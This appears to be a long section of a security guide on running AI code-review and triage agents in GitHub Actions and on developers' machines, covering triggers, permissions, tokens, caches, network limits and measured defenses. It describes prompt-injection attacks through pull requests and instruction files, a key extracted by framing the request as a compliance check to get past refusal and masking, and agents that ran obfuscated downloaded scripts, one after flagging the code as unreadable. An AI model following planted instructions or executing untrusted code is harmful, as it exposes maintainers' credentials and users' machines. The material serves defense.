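OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* calls the default a security risk and recommends the strictest setting. Under the default, an attacker can fix a typo, wait for a maintainer to accept the fix, and then send a malicious change that runs without approval.

One accepted change is weak evidence that a contributor can be trusted, because the maintainer judged the change and not the person. It's also easy to get. The hackerbot-claw account attacked several projects within days, and a similar agent could just as easily correct typos in hundreds of them. Requiring ten accepted changes over a year would make this harder, but a patient attacker could still do it, and somebody could steal an honest contributor's account.

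Even a trusted author can submit untrusted text. A member may copy in code from another project, and a bot that updates packages may quote a package's release notes. A rule about authors therefore reduces the outside text that reaches an agent but doesn't remove all of it.

The approval settings don't apply to `pull_request_target`, so a project that uses this trigger for AI reviews has to add its own check.

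Drupal, a system for building websites, has planned to choose an AI review tool and test it separately on code written by people and code written by AI. hestenet proposed the test in *Run an experiment to test AI review of Merge Requests*, in response to AI-written changes that ignore Drupal's coding standards or rewrite far more than they should. The test projects would come from Drupal's AI initiative or from other maintainers willing to try the tool, so no maintainer would have to accept it.

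Such a trial could show where AI review is useful, but the plan doesn't include hostile code. A project would also struggle to turn the result into a security rule, because contributors declare how much they used AI by ticking boxes on Drupal's issue form, and an attacker can tick whichever box gets the lighter treatment.

### Who starts the agent

An agent can start automatically when a pull request arrives, or wait until someone requests it. The developers of GDAL, a library that many mapping programs use to read geographic data, discussed this choice in April 2026. In *Integrating AI assisted code review for PR in OSGeo/GDAL?*, Rouault (2026) proposed making AI reviews available on demand.

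Even Rouault had tried Google's and GitHub's AI reviewers on a personal copy of the project. They found real problems, including some that people would probably have missed, with an acceptable number of false alarms. Rouault still didn't want them to review every change, because some are too trivial to benefit and the extra comments and notifications would be a nuisance. Rouault also ruled out replacing human reviewers, partly because an AI tool "will never say your PR is a bad idea".

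Reviews on demand can also improve security. If a maintainer has to request each review, a stranger can't trigger the agent by opening a pull request. This benefit disappears if anyone can type the command in a comment.

Automatic reviews save maintainers work, an advantage that GDAL would partly give up. In a reply under the same title, Choinière (2026) described MegaLinter, a project that uses the free version of a review tool called Bugbot. Outside contributors usually correct simple mistakes once or twice after the AI review, so the maintainers have much less to look at. The free version's monthly limit on reviews reduces the noise, but an attacker could use up the month's reviews by opening many pull requests.

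From July 20, turning on GitHub's Code Quality product also made Copilot review every pull request to a project's main branch. Users objected that they should decide whether to add a reviewer, and by August 7 GitHub (2026) had reversed the change.

According to *Security*, the document that accompanies Anthropic's package for GitHub, by default only people with write access to the repository can start the agent. Bots can't start it unless the project allows them to.

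This check applies to the person who starts the agent, who may not be the author of the code. If a stranger opens a pull request and the workflow starts automatically, the stranger fails the check and gets no review. If a maintainer then posts a comment asking Claude for a review, the maintainer passes and Claude reads the stranger's text. The check lets maintainers decide when that happens, but it doesn't make the text safer.

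A project can lift the restriction with the `allowed_non_write_users` setting. *Security* calls this a significant risk and says it should be used only in workflows with very few permissions, such as one that can only label issues. Cline let everyone start its agent and also gave the agent a command line. sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule*, which documents a check for dangerous workflow settings, rates allowing access to every GitHub user as a critical risk and the default as a minimal one.

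Fifteen days after Adnan Khan published the flaw in Cline's workflow, OctavianGuzu (2026) added a safeguard to the package's own repository in *Add non-write users check workflow*. When a pull request adds or changes the setting, a workflow posts a comment with a request for a security review. Other projects could copy this, since one line in a long configuration file is easy to overlook. The permission check itself can have bugs, though, and Sood describes a high-severity one in *Claude Code Action Bug*.

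Until October 8, anyone with a paid Copilot license could request a Copilot review in any repository they had access to. GitHub then introduced a setting that accepts requests only from people whose license comes from the organization or enterprise that owns the project (*Copilot code review*, 2026). If an organization turns the setting on, the administrators of its repositories can't turn it off.

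A maintainer who starts an agent by hand also has to make sure that it processes the version they reviewed. A contributor could show the maintainer a harmless change and replace it just before the agent starts. OWASP recommends including the reviewed commit's identifier in the command, so that the workflow downloads that version. A project can also start the workflow with a label, which a stranger can't apply, and have it use the version that was current when the label was added. In both cases the maintainer should read the raw text first, because the normal page doesn't show HTML comments.

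### Which files it touches

A misleading sentence in the date library's documentation can make the agent's review wrong, but a malicious line in its build script can give an attacker control of the machine if the agent runs the build. Maintainers can therefore let an agent start on ordinary source files while holding back changes to build scripts, workflows and lists of dependencies until a person has read them.

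Agent instruction files belong in the second group even if the agent runs nothing, because most of the models that Isbarov and colleagues tested followed an attacker's version.

GitHub made this rule more important in July. Copilot's reviewer used to take its instructions from the branch that a change would merge into. GitHub (2026) switched it to the branch that contains the change and added CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and REVIEW.md to the files it reads. Teams can now test new instructions before merging them, but a stranger who edits one of these files in a pull request may be writing the instructions for reviewing that pull request.

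GitHub advises large organizations to have a person review every change, including changes to agent configuration. That keeps a malicious instruction file out of the project, but it may not protect the AI review, which can happen before any person has looked at the change.

GitHub's November update, *Copilot code review* (2026), gives administrators a more direct remedy. They can use GitHub's programming interface to control whether reviews in a repository use custom instructions. They can also retrieve a list of the instructions that Copilot reported using for a comment. A maintainer who finds a suspiciously mild review could check that list to see whether the contributor's file had influenced it.

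Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes an approval feature with a policy file that sets how many people must approve a change to each part of a project. The feature reads the policy from the project's default branch, so a contributor can't use a pull request to loosen the rules that apply to it. If several rules match, the strictest one applies.

Maintainers can also keep certain files away from the agent. Since June, Copilot's reviewer has skipped files that administrators exclude, as GitHub (2026) announced. This is useful for confidential material, but an attacker could exploit it, because the agent won't comment on a harmful change in an excluded file. Copilot's overview lists the skipped files, which a person has to review.

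Other rules restrict merging rather than what the agent may process. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) announces one such rule, with which a project can require two reviews from its security team for any change to its login code. An attacker who has fooled the agent would still have to get the change past two people who know that code well.

### What the agent may do

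An agent that runs a change can see what the code does instead of inferring it from reading. But a stranger's code can do harm as soon as it runs, so a small project might at first limit its agent to reading changes and leave the tests to an ordinary workflow with no access to secrets.

Teams should check what a vendor means by "review", because the meaning can change. GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) announced in September that Copilot now uses a broader set of command-line tools to check the code. Since July, projects have also been able to give the reviewer its own setup steps, such as installing dependencies. If a step installs the dependencies listed in the contributor's version of the project, it may run code that the contributor chose.

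A firewall has restricted Copilot's network access during reviews since July, but it doesn't work on self-hosted runners, machines a project provides itself. OWASP advises public projects not to use self-hosted runners at all, since anyone who can open a pull request may be able to run code on them.

According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot can also look beyond the repository during a review by using outside tools that the team has connected, such as an incident tracker. It is more likely to do so if the pull request's description refers to something stored there. In a public project, strangers can write those descriptions. The tools are on by default for reviews, but administrators can switch them off.

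Agents that can change things need the tightest limits on who can start them. In GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), only people with write access could start the agent that edits code, and they had to mention it by name. Other people can still comment, but their comments don't start it. A project can let everyone start an agent that only chooses a label from a fixed list.

### Whether its verdict counts

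Many projects require at least one approval before anyone can merge a change. Since September 1, 2026, Copilot has been able to give that approval through an option that is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The October change to who may request a review didn't affect approvals.

GitHub lets administrators choose the file paths where Copilot may approve changes, and an enterprise can forbid Copilot approvals everywhere. If the contributor adds new commits, GitHub cancels the approval, so an attacker can't get a harmless version approved and then add malicious code under the same approval.

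In the German article *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, Cornelißen (2026) considers Copilot's ability to approve pull requests better built than the headlines suggest, but thinks it is the first such feature that developers should discuss with somebody outside their team before turning it on. A company may have promised its customers or auditors that a second person looks at every change, and Copilot's approval would satisfy GitHub's rule but not that promise.

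On a public project, somebody with write access still has to merge the change. But if the project requires one approval and Copilot gives it, that person can merge the change without having read the code. Gong and colleagues showed that a persistent attacker can get an AI reviewer to approve vulnerable code.

Anthropic's guide lists several ways in which a change can merge although nobody but its author has looked at it:

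- The team never made the Claude Approvals check compulsory on GitHub, so the check only gives information.
- The policy asks for one person, and the author counts as that person.
- GitHub accepts Claude's approval as the one approval that its own rule requires.
- The policy lets Claude approve without requiring a code review first, so Claude may approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

None of these requires an attack. They come from combining rules that each look reasonable, so a team should test the combination with a harmless pull request before relying on it. Anthropic also offers an observe mode, which shows a policy's decisions without enforcing them.

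A policy can rely on facts about a change, such as the number of changed lines, or on a model's judgment of how risky the change is. Facts are the better basis for outside code because an attacker can't make GitHub list a changed file as unchanged, but might get a model to rate a dangerous change as routine and needing fewer reviewers.

The safest way to use the agent's verdict is to let it only add scrutiny. If the agent objects, the pull request goes to a more experienced maintainer, and if it approves, the usual human review goes ahead. An attacker then gains little from a false approval, as long as the reviewers don't relax when they see it. False objections take up some time, and the project saves less work because a person still has to read every change.

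### Rules for the date library

The date library's maintainers could combine these choices as follows:

| Contribution | Who starts the agent | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| A member's pull request | Starts automatically | Read the change, run the tests and comment |
| An outsider's change to ordinary code or documentation | A maintainer, for one specific commit | Read the change and comment |
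| An outsider's change to build scripts, workflows, dependencies or agent instruction files | A maintainer, after reading those files | Read the change and comment |
| An issue from anyone | Starts automatically | Choose one of five labels |

If a pull request fits two rows, the stricter one applies, and the agent's approval never counts towards merging. Most of this needs only a few settings and a short workflow. The main extra work for maintainers is starting the agent by hand for outsiders, and contributors may wait a day or two for comments that an automatic reviewer would have posted within minutes. MegaLinter's experience suggests that some contributors would have used those comments to improve their pull requests before a maintainer looked at them.

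### A break-even calculation

Whether AI review is worth the risk also depends on how much it saves and how much a compromise would cost. This example uses an invented project and illustrative figures.

The project receives 1,000 outside pull requests a year. An agent saves the project's maintainers 10 minutes on each, and their time is worth $100 an hour. If an attacker took over the project through the agent, the damage would be $5 million.

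The agent saves 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, which is worth about $16,700 a year. Dividing this by the possible loss gives the break-even point:

$16,700 ÷ $5,000,000 ≈ 0.33%

The project gains on average if the agent raises the yearly chance of a compromise by less than 0.33 percentage points, and loses if the increase is larger. Only the added risk matters, because someone could attack the project through its packages or ordinary workflows even without an agent.

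Nakibly and Babo found an average of one hidden attack in every 3.3 million items. At that rate, the project would receive about 0.0003 attacks a year. Even if every attack succeeded, the yearly chance of a compromise would be about 0.03%, and the expected loss would be about $1,500. The saving is eleven times as large, so the decision looks easy at the average rate.

But that average includes projects that have no agent and little worth stealing, and it counts only attacks that use hidden text. If the count missed ten of every eleven attacks, and every attack succeeded, the expected losses would equal the gains even for an average project.

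A popular project is in a very different position. Google's Gemini command-line tool received roughly one hidden attack per 2,400 items after the first. At that rate, the example project would receive about 0.4 attacks a year, and the result would depend on how often an attack succeeds:

| Chance that one attack succeeds | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | $4,200 |
| 0.8% | $16,700 (break-even) |
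| 3.1% | $65,000 |
| 100% | $2.1 million |

The 0.2% and 3.1% are the single-attempt rates for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Anthropic's tests, so the choice of model could decide whether the project gains or loses. The last row is for an attacker who has copied the workflow and practiced until the attack works every time. These losses are probably too high for the attacks in the count, since many of the attackers wanted much less than control of a project. They could be too low for attackers who notice that a valuable project has just added an agent.

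The saving is uncertain too. If false alarms take up eight of the ten minutes, the saving falls to about $3,300 and the break-even chance to 0.07%. If the model cost $1.60 per pull request, as Gong and colleagues' more careful reviewer did, that would take another $1,600 off the saving. But the calculation leaves out the value of the bugs the agent finds, and finding one serious bug could be worth more than all the time saved.

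Starting the agent by hand is cheap by comparison. If a maintainer takes 15 seconds to decide whether to start it on each pull request, this adds up to about four hours a year, or $420. That is worth paying even if this check removes only a small part of the risk.

The maintainers have little influence over how often people attack them, but they can change what an attack could cost:

| Possible loss | Break-even chance per year |
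|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.33% |
| $500,000 | 3.3% |
| $50,000 | 33% |
| $16,700 | 100% |

Suppose the agent can't reach the publishing token, and the most valuable thing an attacker can steal is a model key with a spending limit of $500 a month. Even if an attacker spent the full amount every month, the project would lose $6,000 a year, which is less than it gains from using the agent. The maintainers could then decide without knowing the attack rate, which nobody can estimate well for a single project.

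This only works if the agent's verdict doesn't determine what gets merged. An agent without access to secrets can still approve a backdoor, and if the maintainers merge it because of that approval, the possible loss is $5 million again.

Much of that loss could fall on other people. When somebody tampered with Cline's release, the unwanted program was installed on users' computers, while the triage agent had saved time for Cline's developers. A project that counts only its own losses will therefore accept more risk than its users would. Even if it counts everyone's losses, an average gain of a few thousand dollars may not justify a small chance of a disaster that the project couldn't survive.

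## Limiting what the agent can reach

Suppose the date library's maintainers find it too slow to start every review by hand, and let the agent review each outside pull request as soon as it arrives. Somebody may eventually fool the agent, so the workflow should leave it with little to steal or change. The simplest measures take a line or two in the workflow file, while others split the workflow into several parts or make the agent less useful.

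### The token left on disk

A workflow usually begins with `actions/checkout`, GitHub's standard step for downloading the project. The step uses the `GITHUB_TOKEN` to fetch the code and leaves a copy of the token on the runner so that later steps can send changes back without logging in again. Older versions put the copy in the project's Git settings, and newer ones in a separate temporary file. An agent that can search the runner's files can find it in either place. Isbarov and colleagues got OpenAI's agent to post a working token in a comment this way.

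The setting `persist-credentials: false` stops the step from keeping the copy. An agent that only reviews code never sends code back, so it doesn't need the copy. Isbarov and colleagues recommend the setting to every project that uses the step, with or without an AI agent.

It doesn't protect the key that the harness needs to call its model, though. Google's harness hides that key from the commands its agent starts, but an attacker still got the agent to recover the key from the harness's process by putting instructions in a GEMINI.md file.

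### Permissions that expire

A stolen token is less useful to an attacker if it can't change anything. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) explains that GitHub made the default token read-only in February 2023, but only for new organizations and repositories. Owners of older projects had to opt in, so a long-running project may still give its workflows a token that can change the code. Developers can avoid depending on the default by listing the permissions each workflow needs. The date library's reviewer, for example, needs permission to read code and comment on pull requests.

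Houwing also describes a setting from 2022 that stops workflows from approving pull requests. GitHub left approvals on to avoid breaking existing workflows, so maintainers have to check this setting too.

For projects that let strangers start the agent, Anthropic's *Security* recommends using the token GitHub creates for each job, which expires when the job ends. A personal access token stays the same across runs, so an attacker could collect it in pieces.

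Even a tightly restricted agent could leak a permanent key. If a triage agent can only choose one of five labels, each choice carries log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information. A random key of 40 letters and digits contains about 238 bits, so an attacker who got the agent to read the key and encode it in its choices would need about 103 issues to extract it. That would be slow and conspicuous, but it could work. If every job used a new token, the attacker would get only a small piece of each one.

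### Fewer tools

Most of the credential thefts in GitInject relied on the agent running a command. Removing the command line blocked every such theft the researchers tested, including the theft of Google's model key, but it also blocked one useful task that needed a command line.

An agent without a command line can still do harm if it can write. Microsoft found an attack on a triage agent in a copy of a large documentation project. The agent could search the repository, read files and open pull requests. Somebody posted what looked like a request for diagnostic features, with exact steps for the agent to follow, and the agent added invisible malicious code to a documentation page. If a maintainer had merged the change, the code could have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft thinks the attacker was using the copy to test what worked.

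The number of tools therefore matters less than what they can change. If an agent needs a tool that changes things, a project can limit how often the agent uses it. Anthropic's package has a setting for this, which a project could use to allow, for example, two label changes per run.

The date library could go further and give its reviewer no tools. The workflow would put the diff into the prompt, and an ordinary script would post the agent's reply. The agent would then miss problems that are only visible in files the pull request doesn't touch, such as another function that depends on the old behavior. If those problems matter, the maintainers can add a tool that can read only one thing on the runner, the project's own version of the code.

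### Instruction files that arrive with the change

Isbarov and colleagues also tried deleting every Markdown file from the downloaded code before the agent started. This removed any CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md that a stranger had added. It also removed the documentation, so the agent could no longer check whether a change had made it out of date.

A less drastic method is to keep the two versions of the project apart. *Security* recommends downloading the project's own version into the main working folder, where the agent starts, and putting the stranger's version in a subfolder if the agent needs it.

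Some configuration files are dangerous even if the model ignores everything in them. Anthropic's package used to read `.mcp.json`, which lists extra tools for the harness to start, from the stranger's version of the project. The harness started them all, so an attacker could run code on the runner without fooling the model, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47751*. Since version 1.0.74, the package has replaced that file and the `.claude` folder with the project's own copies before the agent starts. Rapid7 doesn't mention CLAUDE.md among the replaced files, so maintainers should check how their version handles it.

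Any list of files to remove will go out of date. Google's tool also accepts custom commands in another file format, and Anthropic's accepts custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test whether attackers could use these, but a filter for Markdown files would miss them. It is safer to take every file from the project's own version and show the agent the stranger's changes only as a diff. A malicious CLAUDE.md would still appear in the diff, but as material under review, where models resist instructions much better.

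### Caches and release credentials

Cline's agent had read-only permissions, but its workflow could still write to a cache that the release workflow used. Attackers have exploited the same gap without an AI agent. In December 2024, according to Houwing, attackers got into the build of Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library, through a malicious branch name and poisoned its cache. The release workflow then built two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. The attackers uploaded two more with a publishing token that nobody had revoked.

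In May 2026 somebody attacked TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, through a job that was supposed to be read-only. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* explains that GitHub's permissions didn't cover the cache, so the job could write to it anyway.

The restriction GitHub introduced in June closes this route for workflows that outsiders can start on the main branch, which would include one like Cline's. Maintainers can still opt a workflow out by requesting a writable cache, but GitHub warns that this brings the risk back. Those who build releases without a cache, as Cline now does, don't depend on the restriction.

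The publishing token should also be out of the reviewer's reach. In March, GitHub (2026) announced plans to let projects tie a secret to a particular branch or workflow, so that an unexpected workflow would not receive it. Microsoft recommends a separate model key for each workflow, with an alert if somebody uses the key from a new address. If the reviewer's key leaks, the maintainers can then tell which workflow it came from and cancel it without stopping the others.

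### Network access

GitHub's own runners can connect to any address on the internet, which makes it easy for an attacker to send out stolen data. GitHub's March plan included a firewall outside the runner's virtual machine, so that even an attacker who controlled the whole machine couldn't switch it off. GitHub aimed to offer a preview between late September and late December. Projects can also use a separate product such as StepSecurity's Harden-Runner, which has been able to block outgoing connections on GitHub's macOS and Windows runners too since July.

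A team can record which addresses its workflow uses, then block all others. The list takes some upkeep, since a workflow that legitimately needs a new address will break until somebody adds it.

A review agent that can reach only its model and GitHub can still leak secrets in its comments or, on a public project, in workflow logs that anyone can read. Anthropic's package omits the full output of the agent's tools from these logs by default. Turning on GitHub's debug mode restores it, so a maintainer fixing a broken workflow can accidentally publish its secrets.

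### Checking the output before posting it

A project can also hold back whatever the agent writes until other software has checked it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how Agentic Workflows, the feature that Sasi Levi attacked in GitLost, does this. GitHub's engineers designed the feature assuming that the agent would try to misuse anything it could reach.

The agent runs behind a firewall in a container, a closed-off part of the runner. The container holds no secrets, so when the agent calls its model, a separate container adds the key to the request. The agent can read from GitHub but can't change anything there, so it puts its comments and proposed changes in a queue.

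After the agent shuts down, ordinary software goes through the queue. It rejects any kind of change the team hasn't allowed, limits how many changes the agent can make (three pull requests per run, for example) and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes another job that looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code before anything reaches the project.

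These limits make the agent harder to set up and somewhat less capable. A coding agent needs compilers and other programs. GitHub's engineers gave the agent a read-only view of the runner's files, with selected folders hidden, so that they wouldn't have to install all those programs again inside the container. This is a compromise, because somebody has to choose the right folders to hide.

Teams can also undo much of the protection, which doesn't cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs, as InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out. Agentic workflows ignore pull requests from forks by default, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, so the date library's maintainers would have to change that setting before the agent could review a stranger's work.

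Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* points out that these layers don't make up for a credential that lets the agent read too much. The private README in GitLost didn't look like a password, so a filter for secrets would not have stopped it.

### GitInject's comparison of defenses

Isbarov and colleagues measured how several of these defenses affected nine attacks and five useful review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, noticing missing tests and spotting outdated documentation. Four of the attacks were designed to steal credentials, four to make the reviewer overlook a flaw, and one to run up the owner's bill. The researchers ran each task and attack five times with each defense.

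| Defense | Useful tasks kept | Attacks still succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| No token left on disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Fewer tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Markdown files removed | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Reviews for trusted authors only | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Cheap combination: no token on disk, fewer tools, Markdown files removed | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
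| Full combination: the cheap one, for trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The low-overhead combination of defenses stopped seven attacks but also kept the agent from completing one useful task. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for projects that want automatic reviews of outside contributions.

Restricting reviews to trusted authors stopped all nine attacks by itself, because they all came from outsiders and the agent never saw them. It would never see an honest stranger's pull request either. The restriction also doesn't protect against a malicious instruction file that somebody has already merged. The full combination can therefore make sense even though it keeps fewer tasks than the author restriction alone.

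Removing the agent's ability to merge stopped none of the attacks, because the attackers got what they wanted, the token or the misleading review, before any merge. It is still worth doing, since it prevents a misleading review from automatically putting bad code into the project.

Scores of 5 of 5 and 4 of 5 differ by only one task, and the researchers chose the attacks to cover different methods, so the table can't show what share of real attacks each defense would stop. The comparison also leaves out manual approval, which blocks everything until a maintainer grants it and then offers no further protection.

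### What gets past the cheap combination

Even with limited tools, an attacker can still run up the owner's bill by submitting long pull request descriptions, because the project pays for the model to read them whatever tools the agent has. This is fairly easy to contain. GitHub accepts descriptions of up to 65,536 characters, but the workflow can refuse to send the model any that are much longer than normal. Some honest contributors also write long descriptions, so the maintainers would have to review those pull requests themselves. A spending limit on the API key caps the cost of anything the length check misses.

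The other attack that got past the technical limits was a pull request description that persuaded the reviewer to overlook a flaw. It's hard to think of a technical limit that would stop this, but a better model would have helped, since the newest model the researchers tested from each of the three big developers ignored this particular description.

To steal a token, an agent has to do something unusual that software can block or detect, such as opening a certain file or posting a certain string. These checks don't catch an attack that makes the agent overlook a flaw, because the agent reads the change and posts a normal-looking comment that doesn't mention the flaw. A filter could notice the omission only if it already knew about the flaw, and a project with such a filter would have little need for the agent.

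Removing instruction files stopped three of the four attacks on the reviewer's judgment. For the fourth, the date library's maintainers could run a second review of the code without the title and description. An attacker could still write misleading comments in the code, and this reviewer couldn't check whether the change does what its author says. But if a security flaw appears only in the review without the description, a maintainer has a good reason to look closely. Running both reviews roughly doubles the cost of the model.

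### Separating the reader from the tools

The Google DeepMind design mentioned on Hacker News pairs a model that reads untrusted text but has no tools with a planning model that never receives that text.

Suppose the date library's maintainers ask for a review of every pull request, and want their most experienced colleague to look at any change that affects security. The planning model sees only this request and turns it into a fixed series of steps:

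1. Fetch the change.
2. Have the reading model write a review and answer whether the change affects security.
3. Post the review.
4. If the answer is yes, notify the experienced maintainer.

Ordinary software then carries out the steps. It gives the change to the reading model, stores the answers and posts the review without showing it to the planning model. A sentence hidden in the code can't add a fifth step, such as printing a password, because the plan was complete before either model could read the sentence.

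The sceptic's objection on Hacker News still applies, because the reading model's answers affect what the software does. If the attacker gets the model to answer "no" to the question about security, the software follows the plan and skips the notification. The review can also leave out the flaw. As with Choi and colleagues' forged records, the attacker has supplied bad data without giving the planning model any instructions.

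The maintainers can reduce this risk by having ordinary software notify the experienced maintainer whenever a change touches the parser or the dependency list, regardless of the reading model's answer. They can't safeguard the review itself this way, because only the reading model can write it.

The design also makes the agent less flexible. A good reviewer often decides which file to open next based on what it has just read, so a plan that fixes the files in advance may cause the review to miss things. If the reading model can ask for more files, the stranger's text again influences which ones are opened, though this does little harm as long as every available file is public. Triage with a fixed list of labels needs almost none of the flexibility that the design removes.

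### Flaws in the limits

Work that Microsoft published in June 2026 on Anthropic's package shows how a sensible limit can fail. The package automatically withheld secrets from the agent's commands when a project let people without write access start the agent.

But the tool for reading files ran inside the harness's own process, where the key still was. Linux exposes a process's settings as a file, and Microsoft's researchers got the agent to open it.

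The researchers still had to get the key out. Claude would probably have refused to print something that was obviously a key, and GitHub hides text that matches the pattern of a known credential. Both protections depended on recognizing the key, so the researchers presented the request as a compliance check and had Claude alter the key before printing it, which got past both.

Anthropic fixed the flaw on May 5, in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code, by preventing the tool from opening several sensitive system files. That blocks the route Microsoft used. GitHub keeps the key in a different container, which is stronger protection because it doesn't depend on anyone having listed the right files.

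Microsoft's researchers first let an AI model examine the running system for an hour, and it found nothing useful. They found the flaw after giving the model the package's code and directing its search. So a team that spends an afternoon trying and failing to break its own setup has learned fairly little about what a determined attacker could do.

Other researchers got around the check on who may start the agent. *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the check trusted any GitHub App (a program with its own GitHub identity), whatever its permissions, so an attacker could create an App and have it open an issue. The researcher RyotaK found that Anthropic's own repository for the package used the vulnerable workflow, so an attacker might have been able to add malicious code to the package and reach the projects that use it. Anthropic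 has fixed this too, but said that attackers had used some variants before the flaw became public.

Starting the agent by hand didn't rule out such problems either. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw that let a collaborator who wasn't allowed to start Claude wait for a maintainer to start a run and then slip new text into it.

Installing updates promptly fixes known flaws, but many projects pin a package to one exact version to protect themselves if somebody takes over the package and publishes a malicious update. According to OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q*, projects that followed Anthropic's latest version got the repair for `.mcp.json` automatically, while those that had pinned a vulnerable version had to update it themselves. A project that pins its packages therefore needs somebody, or an update bot, to watch for security fixes.

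Maintainers can also test the agent's limits by copying the workflow to a private test repository, replacing the real key with a worthless one, and trying to extract it. It's best to send tool requests, such as one to open the file that holds the key, straight to the harness without using the model, because a refusal by the model could hide a gap in the limits. Maintainers should repeat the test after each update, because a new version may add a tool that the old limits don't cover.

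## Working on outside code on a developer's own machine

A developer's laptop holds years of keys, files and logins, and an attacker who gets in can stay. That is harder on a GitHub runner, because GitHub discards it after each job, along with anything an attacker left on it. Still, the date library's maintainers will sometimes want to download a stranger's pull request and have an agent get it running, and developers do the same with whole projects they find online.

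### What the agent inherits

On a laptop, the agent's commands normally have the developer's permissions. Besides login keys and cloud accounts, they can often reach tokens in project files or environment variables (settings a program inherits from the terminal that started it), according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. They can usually also change files. Some settings files in the home folder run whenever the developer opens a terminal, so an attacker who adds a line to one of them can run commands again after the agent has finished.

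Harnesses also set some limits. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in manual mode prompts the developer before its file tools read anything outside the project folder, but in auto mode it reads without prompting. Shell commands can bypass this limit. When the developer Freitag had Claude Code compare a key in the project with one stored elsewhere, it ran an ordinary comparison command that read both without a prompt. A harness can inspect a command before starting it, but as NVIDIA points out, it can't monitor or control what the program does afterwards. NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce the limits because it can do both.

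### Before the first request

A stranger's code can run before the developer asks the agent to do anything. A project may contain configuration files that tell the harness to start helper programs. The `.mcp.json` file that caused trouble in Anthropic's package for GitHub is one example. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that four command-line agents (Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and Copilot) started these programs as soon as the developer agreed to trust the folder. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that "yes" was the preselected answer in most cases, so the developer only had to press Enter.

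The agent asks for this trust only once, as Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* explains. This is a particular problem with pull requests. The date library's maintainers trusted their own project folder long ago. If one of them checks out a stranger's branch there, the stranger's configuration files can enter the folder without the agent asking again.

As an extra check, OpenAI's Codex requires the user to approve the exact definition of each hook, which is a command that the harness runs at a set moment, such as the start of a session. But Datadog Security Labs notes that this approval doesn't cover the scripts a hook starts, so an attacker could change a script without changing the hook's definition.

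### A repository that looks clean

Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), who work with 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI, demonstrated an attack in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*. It begins when a developer downloads an unfamiliar project and asks Claude Code to get it running, which is an ordinary request.

1. Claude Code reads the setup notes and installs the packages they list.
2. It tries to use the program, which stops with an error message saying that the user must initialize it first.
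3. It runs the initialization command from the message.
4. That command starts a setup script, which looks up a configuration value in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses, and executes whatever comes back.
5. The attacker controls that DNS entry and has put a command there. It gives the attacker a command line on the developer's machine.

The developer sees a message that setup has begun and another that the environment is ready. The attacker can now read every secret in the environment and install something that survives a restart.

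Hall and Engelbrecht stress that no file in the project contains the malicious command, and that every file passes review. The second claim is slightly overstated, since the script contains a line that executes downloaded text, and an experienced reviewer might well object to it. Even that reviewer could not see the command itself, which the attacker can replace at any time without changing the project.

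They don't say how often the attack worked, so it shows only that such an attack is possible. It also needed very little from the agent. A person following the same setup notes would have run the same script, as many people do with new projects every day. But a person might have opened the script first, whereas the agent treated the command as a routine repair.

### A request for a summary

Asking an agent only for a summary sounds safer because it shouldn't require running anything, but it can still lead the agent to a script. In June 2026, veganmosfet tested such a request in *YOLO is Russian Roulette* with approvals switched off, which developers call YOLO mode ("you only live once"). The repository contained a single README with a puzzle. Solving the puzzle led the agent to a website, and from there to a script.

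Codex, running GPT-5.5, downloaded and executed the script in nine of ten new sessions. In one of the nine, it said it would inspect the script first, found deliberately unreadable code, and ran it anyway. In two of the nine, it withheld the developer's environment variables, but the script could still have read files and used the network. In the tenth session, it worked out what the hidden code did and did not run it. GitHub's Copilot, running Claude Opus 4.8, also executed a script from the internet, after reading the first 200 lines and judging them harmless. The malicious code came later in the script.

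With only ten sessions, the true rate for Codex could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and that range applies only to this puzzle. Newer models may run such scripts less often, as the earlier test of Claude Fable 5 showed. Still, the developer had asked only for a summary, and an agent that could only open files in the folder could not have run the script.

### What the developer asks for

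Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, measured how the request given to an agent changes the risk. They planted secret-stealing code in 20 real projects, in two different ways per project, and gave Codex with GPT-5.4 four different jobs. They also varied the wording of the request and the standing instructions, for 1,920 runs in all. The agent could act without approval, and an attack counted as successful if the secret reached the researchers' server.

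| Job | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Running the tests was about five times as risky as fixing a bug, although the malicious code was in the test files in both cases. An agent fixing a bug may never run the malicious test, but an agent told to run the tests will, as would a person who ran them without reading them.

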